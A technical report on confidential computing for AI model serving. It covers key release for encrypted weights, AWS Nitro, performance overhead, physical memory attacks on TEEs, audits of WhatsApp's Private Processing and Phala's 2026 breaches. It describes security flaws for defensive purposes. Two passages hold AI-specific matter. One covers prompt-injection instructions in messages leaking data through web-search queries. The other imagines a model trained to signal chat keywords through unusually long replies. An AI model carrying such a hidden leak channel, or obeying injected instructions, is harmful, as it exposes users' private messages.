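A provider can also call a service confidential when it protects only the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two places where prompts can be decrypted. If they are decrypted at the provider's entry point, the provider can read every prompt before passing it to the protected machine. Prompts are hidden from the provider only if they are decrypted inside the trusted execution environment. Neither choice stops a customer from trying to reconstruct the model from its answers, so the model owner needs separate defences against that.

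### From encrypted weights to a running model

A large model runs mainly on GPUs, so both the CPU and the GPU have to attest before the key service releases any keys. Otherwise, a hostile host could attach a GPU with its protection switched off and read the weights from it.

1. The model owner builds the guest image. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the contents to the inference server, the attestation client, startup code, GPU libraries, certificates and health checks. Remote and interactive logins are disabled.
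2. The model owner encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with another that stays in the key service. The encrypted weights can sit inside the image, on attached storage or on a download server, and anyone who copies them from there gets ciphertext.
3. Whoever runs key release records the measurements it will accept for the firmware, the guest and the GPU. These are called reference values.
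4. The infrastructure operator starts the guest and assigns a whole GPU to it. The host runs no NVIDIA driver of its own.
5. The guest asks for the key. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the guest returns signed evidence that includes the number. A recording of an earlier successful exchange will therefore fail.
6. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values. Under NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, it rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, a changed guest, disabled security features and a GPU in an unapproved state.
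7. If everything matches, the key service sends the key over a secure channel. The guest decrypts the weights in protected memory, passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link and starts to accept requests.

If a host administrator tampers with the image, the virtual machine may still start, but it cannot read the model because the key service withholds the key. The service also withholds the key after a legitimate update until somebody approves the new measurements.

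Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter arrangement, in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights and the processor just passes on the ciphertext. In NVIDIA's design, the guest decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so the guest's operating system and libraries remain in the trusted computing base.

The protection of the GPU link has small gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis presented at a 2026 conference on machine learning systems, concluded that it secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". For example, the driver encrypts the content of its messages to the GPU but leaves the queue's bookkeeping data readable, which is much less serious than exposing the weights. The analysis also found that NVIDIA's proprietary components still make the system hard to analyse, so the absence of worse findings is only limited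 reassurance.

### Which administrators lose access

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes from the trusted computing base everyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre, along with support staff. Its Kubernetes edition also excludes cluster administrators. These people can still do most of their work. For example, a storage administrator can back up encrypted weights without being able to read them. NVIDIA promises that none of them can see weights, keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control", and it separately excludes side channels and physical attacks from the threats it covers.

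NVIDIA also writes that every party is outside the trust boundary of the environment where the model runs. This is true of memory access, but several parties can break confidentiality without that access, so they remain in the trusted computing base.

| Who remains | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Administrators of attestation and key release | Approve a machine that copies the weights |
| Author of the guest image | Add code that sends out prompts or weights |
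| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Ship a flawed attestation client or measurement tool |
| Application developers | Write prompts to a log |
| Infrastructure operator | Cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the guest, which affects availability only |

The model owner usually builds the guest image. It has no reason to steal its own weights but might want the customer's prompts. NVIDIA states that the design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider. A customer can ask for a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build. A customer that runs the servers on its own premises also controls the network, so it can block traffic from the guest to any destination it has not approved.

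Key-release administrators need the closest attention, since one bad approval can undo every other protection. NVIDIA's documents are slightly inconsistent about who these administrators are. The trust model assigns the reference values to a separate authority that has no administrative rights over the host by default, but in the step-by-step flow for Kubernetes, the platform operator and the software supplier register those values. If the operator can do this without the model owner's approval, it can register a guest it has modified, which puts the excluded administrators back in the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* avoids this for the virtual-machine version by giving the model provider control of the policy for the model's key.

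The location of the key service matters as much as its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three:

- A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider can reach it physically and over the network, and could bypass the policy.
- A service on the model owner's machine keeps the provider out. The owner's staff can still decrypt the weights.
- A service inside the trusted execution environment keeps the key from everyone, including the owner's staff. Some of these environments have no lasting storage, so the service may have to stay running permanently to avoid losing the key.

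Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a report from the research organisation RAND effectively requires the last option for its two highest levels of weight security, which are meant to withstand attacks by states.

They also argue that the guarantee fails if a party other than the model owner controls the key service and only software policies protect it. This complicates deployments on a customer's premises. Fortanix, which provides attestation and key release in NVIDIA's example, offers its products as a hosted service or for installation on site. A customer that ran the key service alongside the GPU servers would hold both the encrypted weights and the machine that can decrypt them. The model owner would then depend on whatever hardware protects the keys at that site.

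Old approvals are a further risk. If the model owner retires an image because of a security flaw but forgets to remove its measurements from the policy, an attacker can start the old image and exploit the flaw after the image receives the key. Attestation doesn't prevent this because the image is genuine and still approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing such approvals promptly and logging every use of the key. For the riskiest models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. That leaves an attacker less time, but if staff have to connect the service by hand, a server that restarts at night can't load the weights until someone does so.

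### Virtual machines and Kubernetes compared

NVIDIA publishes one version of the architecture for plain virtual machines and another for Kubernetes. In the Kubernetes version, the cluster still decides where each pod (a group of one or more containers) runs, but each pod starts inside its own small confidential virtual machine instead of sharing the host's kernel. An agent in that machine enforces a fixed policy on outside commands and blocks "kubectl exec", which a cluster administrator would normally use to open a shell. The virtual machine also downloads and unpacks the container image itself, so the host never handles the decrypted contents.

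Cluster administrators who cannot read the guest's memory may still be able to change what the guest does, for instance by pointing it at a malicious volume. Kubernetes normally passes settings to a program through environment variables, configuration objects and mounted storage volumes, all of which administrators control. NVIDIA warns that these settings are untrusted unless they arrive as sealed secrets through the key service.

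The plain version gives administrators fewer ways to do this because the operator launches a single image from a prepared script. Its ban on logins is less strict than Apple's. NVIDIA allows a "break-glass path", an emergency login, if somebody approves it separately, whereas Apple permits none, even during an outage. Anyone with this emergency login has the access that the rest of the design was meant to remove, but a model owner can refuse to release the key to any image that contains it.

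The versions also differ in who writes the trusted code. For plain virtual machines, the model owner builds the whole guest from components that others supply. In Kubernetes, the confidential computing supplier provides the guest system and the model owner adds a container with the model server. The plain version is probably better for a model owner that wants to involve few outside parties, while the Kubernetes version suits customers who already run everything else in Kubernetes.

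For either version, the important tests check that the system refuses what it should. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, in the Kubernetes edition, requires the system to refuse a modified image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired credentials and an attempted "kubectl exec". Showing that the model loads and answers questions is weaker evidence, because it would also do so with the checks turned off.

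### AWS Nitro: a host without a login

A confidential virtual machine lets administrators keep access to the host but blocks them from reading the guest. Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead removed their access to the host. AWS states that its Nitro System, the platform beneath its modern EC2 virtual servers, has no mechanism for any person or system to log in to the host or read a customer's memory. Even operators with the highest privileges must do maintenance through a limited set of administrative commands, none of which returns customer data.

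Dedicated cards, separate from the main board, control the server and handle its input and output. A security chip protects the firmware, and the hypervisor is a minimal program with no shell. According to AWS (2026) conference slides, AWS has also written the restrictions on operators into its service terms, which gives customers a contractual claim if the technical barriers fail.

AWS still writes the hypervisor and firmware, so it stays in the trusted computing base even though its operators no longer have access. A flaw in the hypervisor could expose a guest's memory.

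In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design, as Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, records. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists the seven claims that the consultants examined:

- No employee of the cloud provider can log in to the host.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on the host.
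- No employee can reach content on the host's own storage or on encrypted storage volumes.
- No employee can reach encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation.
- The system always logs access to these commands.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software, and no employee can put code on them directly.

The consultants concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *AWS Nitro System API e Rivendicazioni di Sicurezza*, the Italian edition of the report, explain that an operator needs a short-lived token, valid only for certain machines, to run administrative commands. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period, and a separately protected system records every call. The consultants judged that a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small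 hardware failure. Nitro therefore limits the threat to availability as well as confidentiality, while NVIDIA's design is not meant to protect availability.

Most of the evidence for this came from AWS. The consultants interviewed Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal documents, but they did no practical testing and did not review the code in detail. The scope excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, the general EC2 control plane and physical security. NCC Group states in the report that it cannot attest that the implementation matches the design. A customer has to trust AWS on that, on everything outside the scope, and on every change since early 2023.

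Liguori, an AWS engineer, wrote that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims", and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as third-party verification of the restrictions on operators. Both descriptions are too strong, because NCC Group reviewed the design based on its designers' own account. The review does make it less likely that AWS built in an emergency login, since the engineers would have had to hide it from the consultants. On the claim about signed software, the consultants also relied partly on authorised staff having no incentive to insert malicious code, which is little help against an engineer who has been bribed or threatened.

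Nitro excludes AWS's staff but not the customer's. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends a special server image for locking out the customer's own administrators. Customers could already configure such a server, but they could not verify that a running one had that configuration until September 2025, when AWS (2025) introduced attestation for whole EC2 instances, including those with GPUs. The attestation is good evidence about what the customer's engineers have done, but it is weak evidence about AWS because it comes from a component of AWS's own platform.

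AWS has since applied the design to Mantle, the newer inference engine for Amazon Bedrock, its service for selling access to AI models. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, from December 2025, describes servers with no SSH, serial console or AWS remote-session tool. Software updates need a valid signature to reach the service. The machines that handle weights and prompts also use the new instance attestation. Mantle now supports the latest GPT and Claude models, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*, so the design covers some of the industry's most valuable weights.

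Mantle customers can check less than Private Cloud Compute users. Prompts travel to Mantle over an ordinary encrypted connection, and AWS's post describes no way for the customer's software to check an attestation before sending them or to look up the release in a public log. NCC Group's review does not fill this gap, because it predates Mantle and covered only the Nitro commands.

### What the protection costs in speed

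*Confidential LLM Inference* measured how much hardware isolation slows Llama 2, an open-weight model, on Intel servers and on a GPU. The one-processor figures in the table come from tests with 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers. For the GPU tests, the researchers rented one NVIDIA H100 from Microsoft's cloud and ran the smallest version of the model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Set-up | Compared with | Overhead |
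|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine, one processor | No virtual machine | 1.8–5.4% |
| Confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX), one processor | No virtual machine | 5.5–10.7% |
| Confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX), two processors | No virtual machine | 12.1–23.8% |
| H100 in confidential mode | The same GPU in normal mode | 4.4–7.5% |

Much of the processor overhead comes from virtualisation, which cloud customers already incur. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, TDX added 3.0 to 7.0% overhead on one processor. The two-processor figure is higher because the hardware encrypts data that crosses between the chips, and because Intel's software ignored instructions about which chip's memory to use. On the GPU, the overhead fell as prompts got longer and as the researchers processed more of them together, because the fixed overhead of each encrypted transfer was spread over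 more work.

The GPU figures are encouraging for small models but do not apply to large ones, because a frontier model does not fit on one GPU. The H100's direct links to other GPUs are unencrypted, so confidential traffic between them has to go through the host. Traffic between separate confidential GPU machines runs at no more than about 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without the protection. For a large model spread over several machines, the overhead is probably well above 7.5%.

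Some of the H100's speed also comes from weaker protection, because it does not encrypt its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links between GPUs, and predicts that this will add noticeable overhead. The paper includes no measurements of that overhead because no cloud provider then offered Blackwell chips in confidential mode. NVIDIA has since made a confidential mode generally available for single B200 GPUs, which are Blackwell chips, but the H100 percentages are a poor guide to the B200's speed in that mode.

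Confidential mode also makes GPU allocation less flexible. In the Kubernetes version, a host cannot have some of its GPUs in confidential mode and others in normal mode. If a workload needs several GPUs, all the GPUs on the host must go to one virtual machine, so two customers who each need four GPUs cannot share an eight-GPU server.

A small model with light traffic may be cheapest to run without a GPU. In tests that processed one prompt at a time, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential virtual machine on Intel processors. The costs became equal at about 128 simultaneous prompts, or at far fewer when the prompts were longer.

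### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

NVIDIA treats most physical attacks as out of scope and advises keeping Kubernetes hosts in physically secure data centres. This is sensible when a cloud company owns the building and has little to gain from one customer's model. But when the servers are on the premises of the model owner's customer, the model owner has to rely on that customer for physical security while trying to keep the same customer away from the weights.

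Researchers published three attacks in 2025 that need physical access to a server's memory. One of them, WireTap, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between an Intel processor and its DDR4 memory, and extracted the key the processor uses to sign attestations for SGX, the older Intel technology. An attacker with that signing key can make a malicious machine look genuine, according to Phala (2025), a company that runs a network of confidential machines. The attacker no longer needs the compromised server to do this. A key service that accepts the forged attestation will send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

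Battering RAM, from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that cost about $50 to defeat protections in both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5 memory, and so to servers with Intel TDX, which many current confidential virtual machines use. TEE.fail also showed that stolen processor keys could undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on a genuine confidential virtual machine around the GPU.

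Intel and AMD said their products are not designed to resist such attacks. Phala responded to WireTap by replacing SGX with TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, partly because those platforms use DDR5 and were "outside WireTap's demonstrated scope". TEE.fail, published about four weeks later, removed most of that reassurance.

A model owner can limit the damage by releasing keys only to registered machines, so that an attacker has to reach one of them. If the policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, attackers can buy one and take as long as they need to attack it. Phala said WireTap had not affected its network, because a restricted group of machines holds its master key and arbitrary servers cannot join. Apple's ledger of Google hardware could serve a similar purpose.

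Registration does little to protect a model on the customer's own premises, since the customer has physical access to every registered machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's two highest security levels require trusted execution environments with protection against physical attack. These three attacks make it hard to argue that standard servers meet that requirement. Contracts and tamper-evident cases may be enough for a speech model in a bank's data centre. A developer whose weights would be a target for a state should keep them out of buildings it does not control or inspect.

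### An intruder the host cannot see

Confidential virtual machines prevent the host from searching a guest's memory for intruders, a technique called virtual machine introspection. This loss matters most when an intruder controls the guest's kernel and installs a rootkit, software that hides malicious programs from every tool inside the guest. A rootkit cannot filter what a monitor outside the guest reads directly from memory. Attestation is a poor substitute because it records what the machine loaded, and an intruder may arrive weeks later.

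Researchers have tried two ways to restore the view inside confidential virtual machines. An earlier system, 00SEVen, uses a feature of AMD processors that divides a guest into privilege levels. It puts a monitoring program at the highest level, where the guest's kernel cannot interfere. Arm's confidential machines have no such levels, so *RealmEye* puts the monitor in the small trusted program that manages all the confidential machines on an Arm server. That program can already read their memory, and it sends encrypted results to the guest's owner.

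The host still starts and stops the guest, so a hostile hypervisor that knows when a scan is coming could warn the rootkit to restore the kernel to its normal state until the scan finishes. To prevent this, *RealmEye* can choose its own scan times and hide them from the hypervisor. In tests on Arm's simulator, it detected a real rootkit both when the rootkit hid a process and when it altered the kernel's system call table.

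This design gives no new party access, but it enlarges the most sensitive program on the server, and a flaw in the added code could expose every confidential machine that program manages. *RealmEye* also covers only attacks on the kernel. An intruder may be able to exploit the inference engine and copy the weights from there without altering the kernel.

NVIDIA's reference designs run on Intel and AMD processors, so *RealmEye* would not work with them. In the Fortanix example, operators monitor attestation heartbeats, failed certificate requests, key service use, startup logs and service health. These signals can reveal a machine that fails its checks or requests keys at odd times, but a compromised guest that keeps answering requests could look normal on all of them. A customer's security team therefore cannot inspect a server on its own premises that runs another company's code.

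## The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing: inputs the attestation did not cover

Attestation identifies the code that a confidential machine loaded. The machine also reads settings, hardware descriptions and other data from its host, and these can change what the code does. Before Meta launched Private Processing, its service for adding AI features to WhatsApp, auditors found several such dangerous inputs.

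WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, but a server that summarises a group chat has to hold the messages unencrypted. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised that nobody, including Meta, would be able to access the messages on that server, and that independent researchers could verify this.

### What Meta built and whom it excludes

Private Processing resembles Apple's Private Cloud Compute but runs on hardware that anyone can buy. It uses three kinds of confidential virtual machine, all on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The first, the orchestrator, receives messages from the phone and sends them to the second, where a model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU writes a summary. The orchestrator then sends the summary to the third, where another model checks it against Meta's content standards. The phone verifies only the orchestrator's attestation, and the orchestrator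 verifies those of the other two machines.

Private Processing relies on two outside companies. Fastly runs a relay that hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Cloudflare signs and logs the measurements of each image that Meta submits, and the phone won't connect to a machine whose measurements Cloudflare hasn't signed.

The main people Meta wants to exclude are its own engineers and contractors. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes some who can change the source code or the build system, and others who administer the hosts or can enter the data centres. The design should protect messages even from a group of engineers with lasting physical access to the servers. Against engineers who build a malicious image, it offers only what the auditors call "eventual transparency", meaning that somebody will probably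 discover the image in the log. Meta therefore remains in the trusted computing base as the publisher of the software, as Apple does.

The audit's threat model also leaves some parties trusted. It does not cover collusion between Meta and Fastly or Cloudflare, flaws planted by a hardware maker, or specialised physical attacks on the chips in Meta's data centres.

Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined the system in February 2025, with full access to the source code and deployed machines. They reviewed Meta's fixes in April and May. Their final report, from August 2025, lists 28 findings.

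| Severity | High | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Trail of Bits summarised the audit for other developers in April 2026, in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Meta only partly fixed two high-severity findings, so the post slightly overstates the fixes when it says Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model.

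Four of the high-severity findings show how somebody outside the intended trust boundary could get back in without causing attestation to fail.

### Settings read after the measurement

At startup, the host gives each confidential machine a virtual disk with certificates, log proofs and settings. Some of this data, such as the host's network address and its processor's certificate, differs from server to server, so a single approved measurement could not cover it. Meta left the whole disk out of the measurement.

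One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. On Linux, one environment variable can make a program load extra code. The file could contain any values, so an engineer who could log in to the host could have run their own code inside the confidential machine with full privileges and sent out the messages it processed.

Attestation would still have passed, because the approved image was unaltered. The extra code came from the disk, which the hardware had not measured.

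Meta now accepts only a fixed set of environment variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. The host still supplies the file but can no longer use it to load code. Hess and colleagues would prefer that Meta eventually stop passing outside data in environment variables.

### Hardware tables from the host

An operating system needs a description of the hardware it runs on. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies this description in ACPI tables, which can include small programs that the guest's kernel runs while setting up each device. These programs can read and write the guest's memory, so a hostile hypervisor could gain access to that memory by inventing a device and supplying a program for it.

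The flaw gave host administrators back the access that a confidential virtual machine is supposed to deny them. Memory encryption did not prevent this, because the guest's own kernel did the reading and writing, and the processor decrypts memory for the guest. The attestation still passed because AMD's launch measurement covers only the memory the guest starts with, and the tables arrive later through a separate channel. The auditors confirmed the flaw by using a table to write a harmless marker into the guest's memory.

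Meta replaced the bootloader with one based on Google's open-source Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes a hash of the expected tables, and the bootloader compares the host's tables with it. If the host changes the tables, the comparison fails, and if it changes the expected hash, the measurement no longer matches the log. The auditors also asked Meta to publish the tables themselves, since outsiders cannot tell from a hash what a table does.

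### Firmware that reports its own patch level

A security processor inside each AMD chip signs the attestations. AMD patches its firmware when researchers find flaws, so the WhatsApp app required a minimum patch level. But the app read that level from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in. An attacker who had taken over old, flawed firmware could report the latest patch level.

This meant that users again had to trust engineers who could obtain an unpatched AMD processor and redirect traffic inside Meta's network. These engineers did not need access to Meta's own confidential machines. The attestation passed because a genuine AMD chip had signed it.

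AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key is a more reliable source for the patch level. Each chip derives that key from a built-in secret and its current patch level, and AMD writes the level in the certificate. Firmware can derive the keys for lower levels than its own but not for higher ones. Firmware at level 3 could sign a report that gives its level as 8, but it could not sign with the level 8 key, so the attacker would have to present a certificate for level 3 or below.

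The app now compares the two levels and rejects a mismatch. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026), the minimum levels are fixed in the app's code, and the phone also sends them with each request. The orchestrator compares them with its own minimums and applies the stricter ones to the machines behind it. An old copy of the app still checks the orchestrator against old minimums, so this protection depends partly on users installing updates.

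### Attestations that could be replayed

Each confidential machine could send the same attestation and public key to every phone that connected, because the attestation contained nothing specific to one connection.

Because the attestation included no proof of freshness, an attacker who extracted the private key once could copy it and the attestation to an ordinary server and pose as the confidential machine from then on. Trail of Bits explains that stealing a connection's keys once should normally expose only one session, because each session uses new keys.

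An engineer could buy an AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp image on it outside Meta and take as long as he liked to extract the key. He would then need only enough control of Meta's network to put his server between the phones and the real machines. The attestation would pass because everything in it was true when the chip signed it.

The phone now sends a nonce, a random number used once, at the start of each connection, and the chip signs a new attestation that includes it. Trail of Bits recommends that other developers use a value derived from the whole opening exchange between the two machines, which ties the attestation more closely to one connection.

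A nonce does not help if the attacker has the chip's signing key, because the attacker can then sign any nonce a phone sends. Researchers had already extracted such keys from some AMD chips and published them, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. WhatsApp accepted any genuine AMD processor, regardless of who owned it.

Meta only partly fixed this. It now registers the processors in its servers and publishes a hash of each one's certificate in Cloudflare's log. An outsider can search the log for a chip whose key is known to have leaked, but cannot confirm that the other listed chips are intact. Meta said a future design would let others verify its hosts cryptographically.

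### Unmeasured inputs and the people who supply them

Trail of Bits advises developers to measure every piece of data that a confidential machine loads, or treat it as potentially hostile. By the same rule, if an input is neither measured nor validated, and some value of it would make the system leak data, then whoever supplies it is in the trusted computing base, even if the design documents exclude them. The rule also applies to the phone, which accepted a patch level and an old attestation without validating either. Apple's flaw with files on a writable disk volume was another example of this problem.

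Measuring an input works when its correct value is known in advance and is the same on every machine, though each legitimate change then needs a new approved measurement. Validation allows the value to vary, but whoever writes the check has to anticipate every harmful value. Meta measured the hardware tables and validated the environment variables. That seems the right choice, because a check that recognised every harmful program in a table would be very hard to write.

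Hess and colleagues found more inputs that the attestation did not cover. NCC Group also found others in a separate audit that took 115 person-days, reported in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

| Input | What its supplier could have done | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Attached a device that posed as a protected GPU and copied the data | The machine checks the GPU's attestation before it starts the service |
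| Network interfaces | Given the machine an extra connection for sending data out | The current image has no network interfaces and uses a few controlled channels |
| Choice of log | Approved a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored | Phones accept proofs only from a list of trusted logs |
| Age of a log proof | Kept running an old image with known flaws | Proofs expire, originally after three weeks for machine images |
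| Keys for the relay and login tokens | Given one user a unique key in order to recognise that user's requests | Phones get the keys from Fastly |

heise online's *Writing Help* puts the two audits' combined total at 49 vulnerabilities, but they overlap on at least the last two rows, and many of the 49 are minor.

Expiry dates made the clock another input to protect, because a host that controls it can make an expired proof look valid. Meta now has each confidential machine fetch an authenticated timestamp at startup and measure the time since then with a processor counter that the hypervisor cannot change.

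Meta hashed the files in folders of model weights or prompts in order of file name, but left the names out of the hash. An engineer could have renamed the files while keeping their order, so that the machine read one in place of another without changing the hash. Meta did not fix this, replying that these folders contain no code and that internal reviews make misuse harder. The reply is reasonable for the risk of running hostile code, but a swapped prompt could still change what the model does.

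When the auditors altered a logged file, another check detected the change and printed an error, but the machine started the main service anyway. Meta has fixed this. Trail of Bits believes that Meta could have caught many of the 28 problems by testing what happens when a component misbehaves.

Users' messages are the hardest input to deal with. Nobody can measure them in advance, and each machine serves many people, so a flaw in the code that handles messages could expose one user's chats to another. Meta runs that code in a restricted container to limit the damage.

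### What Meta chose not to fix

Meta left eight findings open and gave a reason for each. Three concern ways to identify the sender of a request from the sender's region and timing, data that Meta already collects about devices, or logs on the phone. Meta considers the timing attack difficult once many people use the service, and has seen no evidence that its logs identify anyone. A fourth is that an attacker could record traffic now and decrypt it with a future quantum computer. Meta says it is working on stronger encryption.

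The length of a summary can also leak information about the chat. Engineers could train a model to write unusually long answers whenever a chat contains certain keywords, then look for large encrypted replies on the network. Meta answered that this would take a sophisticated attack and reveal little about unidentified users. Meta's answer is fair for a single reply, but the people who train the model can still get some information out of the machine.

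The tokeniser finding is harder to dismiss. The tokeniser splits text into the units that a model processes, and its pattern of memory access depends on the text. A host administrator who can observe that pattern might be able to recover parts of a message. The auditors classed the problem as informational but did not test an attack, so the rating is little evidence of how well one would work. Meta said it would follow the research.

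Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group considered attacks on the hardware a lesser concern because they require physical access, special tools and possibly detailed inside knowledge. But some of the insiders Meta wants to exclude have both the access and the knowledge. Trail of Bits recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers, which is the safer advice.

### What outsiders could verify at launch

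Private Processing had no reproducible builds at the time of the audit, which Hess and colleagues rated a high-severity problem. As with Apple's software, reviewers would have had to search the compiled programs for backdoors, and a change to one instruction could be enough to create one.

Meta's own controls were also weak. Staff compiled the bootloader by hand and kept it in internal storage, and the build process used that copy without checking it. A developer with access to the storage could have replaced the bootloader without a second person's review, so individual developers were in effect part of the trusted computing base. The auditors believed that a single engineer could have hidden malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never find.

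Meta now builds each component automatically from recorded source code or checks it against a recorded hash, which makes it much harder for one developer to act alone. Users must still trust Meta as a company, because the images were not fully reproducible when the auditors finished. The auditors marked the finding as partly fixed.

At launch, researchers could look up approved measurements in Cloudflare's log and compare them with any images Meta released, but they could not establish from source code alone that an image was safe. Only contracted reviewers under confidentiality agreements could examine the model weights. Trail of Bits asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it, and to provide tools for running the images on public clouds.

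According to the October 2026 white paper, "eligible researchers" will get access to all code, in a form they can run under conditions close to production. Models and system prompts remain private. Releases with embargoed security fixes can come later, typically within 90 days. Users can also export a report from WhatsApp that contains the attestations of the machines that handled their requests.

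The log itself depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Cloudflare signs and numbers the entries but does not link them cryptographically, so it could later show two researchers different versions of the same entry. Hess and colleagues suggested computing each log hash from the previous one:

*D*ₙ₊₁ = H(*D*ₙ, *T*ₙ₊₁)

Here *D*ₙ is the log's hash after entry *n*, *T*ₙ₊₁ is the next entry and H is a hash function. Two people with the same latest hash then know they have the same history. The auditors rated the finding informational because collusion between Cloudflare and Meta was outside their scope. In October 2026 Meta still described the log as a simple one maintained by a third party.

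NCC Group's consultants similarly concluded that users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in anything that is not open source, to protect its signing keys and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. They recommended open source code and reproducible builds for every part of the system.

### Access that Meta has added by design

The white paper also describes ways for data to leave the machines. Operators cannot log in remotely in production, but they can request a limited set of diagnostics from a program in the attested image. For some features, the phone uses Fastly's relay only while choosing a machine and then connects through Meta's own network, so Meta may see the user's IP address but not the content of the request.

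Web search is a bigger exception. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query from the prompt and the conversation, and the machine sends it unencrypted to Meta's servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, but it allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each prompt, which is enough for a name and a medical condition.

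The white paper is inconsistent about the risk from malicious instructions hidden in messages. The paper says in its threat model that they cannot expose data to outsiders, because features built on Private Processing share nothing with anyone else. But its section on web search describes a feature that does share data, and gives this kind of attack as a reason to limit the number of queries. Meta and the search company are in the trusted computing base for whatever the model puts in a query. Users can read each query in the app, and can remove both companies from the base by turning web search off.

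## The Phala breaches of 2026: management systems left inside the trust boundary

Phala rents confidential virtual machines to software developers and sells access to AI models that run in such machines. Customers choose it because they would rather not trust whoever runs the servers. In June 2026, attackers got into customers' machines through a machine-management interface. By November, attackers had also got into one of Phala's own model servers through a monitoring dashboard. Neither attack depended on breaking the memory encryption.

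### June: a stranger changes the start-up script

Customers use Phala's API to restart their machines, change settings and run other management commands. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that every machine belongs to a workspace, and that the API should carry out a change only for a member of that workspace. Phala's code had two functions for finding a machine by its ID. One returned "not found" if the machine belonged to another workspace, and the other returned any machine on the platform. A few commands used the second.

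The mistake was hard to notice because both functions behave identically for an honest customer, who only asks for their own machines. With help from an AI coding assistant, Phala wrote the command that the attacker later used, and the generated code had no ownership check. The code passed Phala's tests, and the human reviewers missed the problem.

The command sets a machine's pre-launch script, which runs inside the confidential machine just before the customer's containers start. The script runs as root and can read the customer's decrypted secrets. Owners may use it to prepare the machine for their software. The attacker replaced other people's scripts with one that copied their secrets to an outside server. Saving a new script restarts the machine, so the attacker's version ran immediately. Memory encryption did not prevent the theft because the script ran inside the protected machine.

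The script could read passwords and access keys that customers had stored as environment variables, the keys that Phala's key service derives for each application, and credentials for private container registries. It also looked for files such as cryptocurrency wallets, but it could not reach them because customers normally keep them inside their containers, which had not started yet. Phala's list of exposed data does not include prompts or model weights, but a stolen password can give access to another system that holds them.

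| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May, 15:04 | The attacker starts scanning the platform, then tests tools on their own machines |
| 31 May, 22:26 | First confirmed change to a customer's machine |
| 1 June, 14:47 | A customer reports something odd |
| 1 June, 15:47 | Phala fixes the bug |
| 1 June, 15:53 | Phala has stopped the affected machines and undone the changes |

The attacker began with three machines in one customer's workspace, then ran two automated rounds against 170 and 165 machine IDs, which altered about 100 different machines. The attack lasted about a day, and the attacker was changing customers' machines for more than 17 hours of it. Phala logged every change, which made the changes quick to undo, but nobody was watching the log as they happened.

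Some of the IDs came from a public list of applications, since withdrawn, and others from public attestation data. Publishing attestations lets outsiders check a machine, and here it also helped an attacker find targets. This is a minor drawback, because knowing an ID should not give anyone control of the machine.

### Whoever can change the program is trusted

As Phala reports, the breach did not affect the TEE hardware or the chain of attestation, but the customers' secrets also depended on the management API. The customers' trusted computing base therefore included the API, the people who wrote and deployed it, and, while the bug existed, anyone with a Phala account and a machine's ID. The API is also part of the control plane, which Phala lists as unaffected, apparently because the attacker probed some of the platform's own machines and altered none.

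The altered machines should have had different measurements from the originals, and attestation should have shown the difference. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), a review of the open-source software that Phala uses to run containers in confidential machines, the pre-launch script is part of each application's configuration. A starting machine adds a hash of that configuration to its measurements before it receives any keys.

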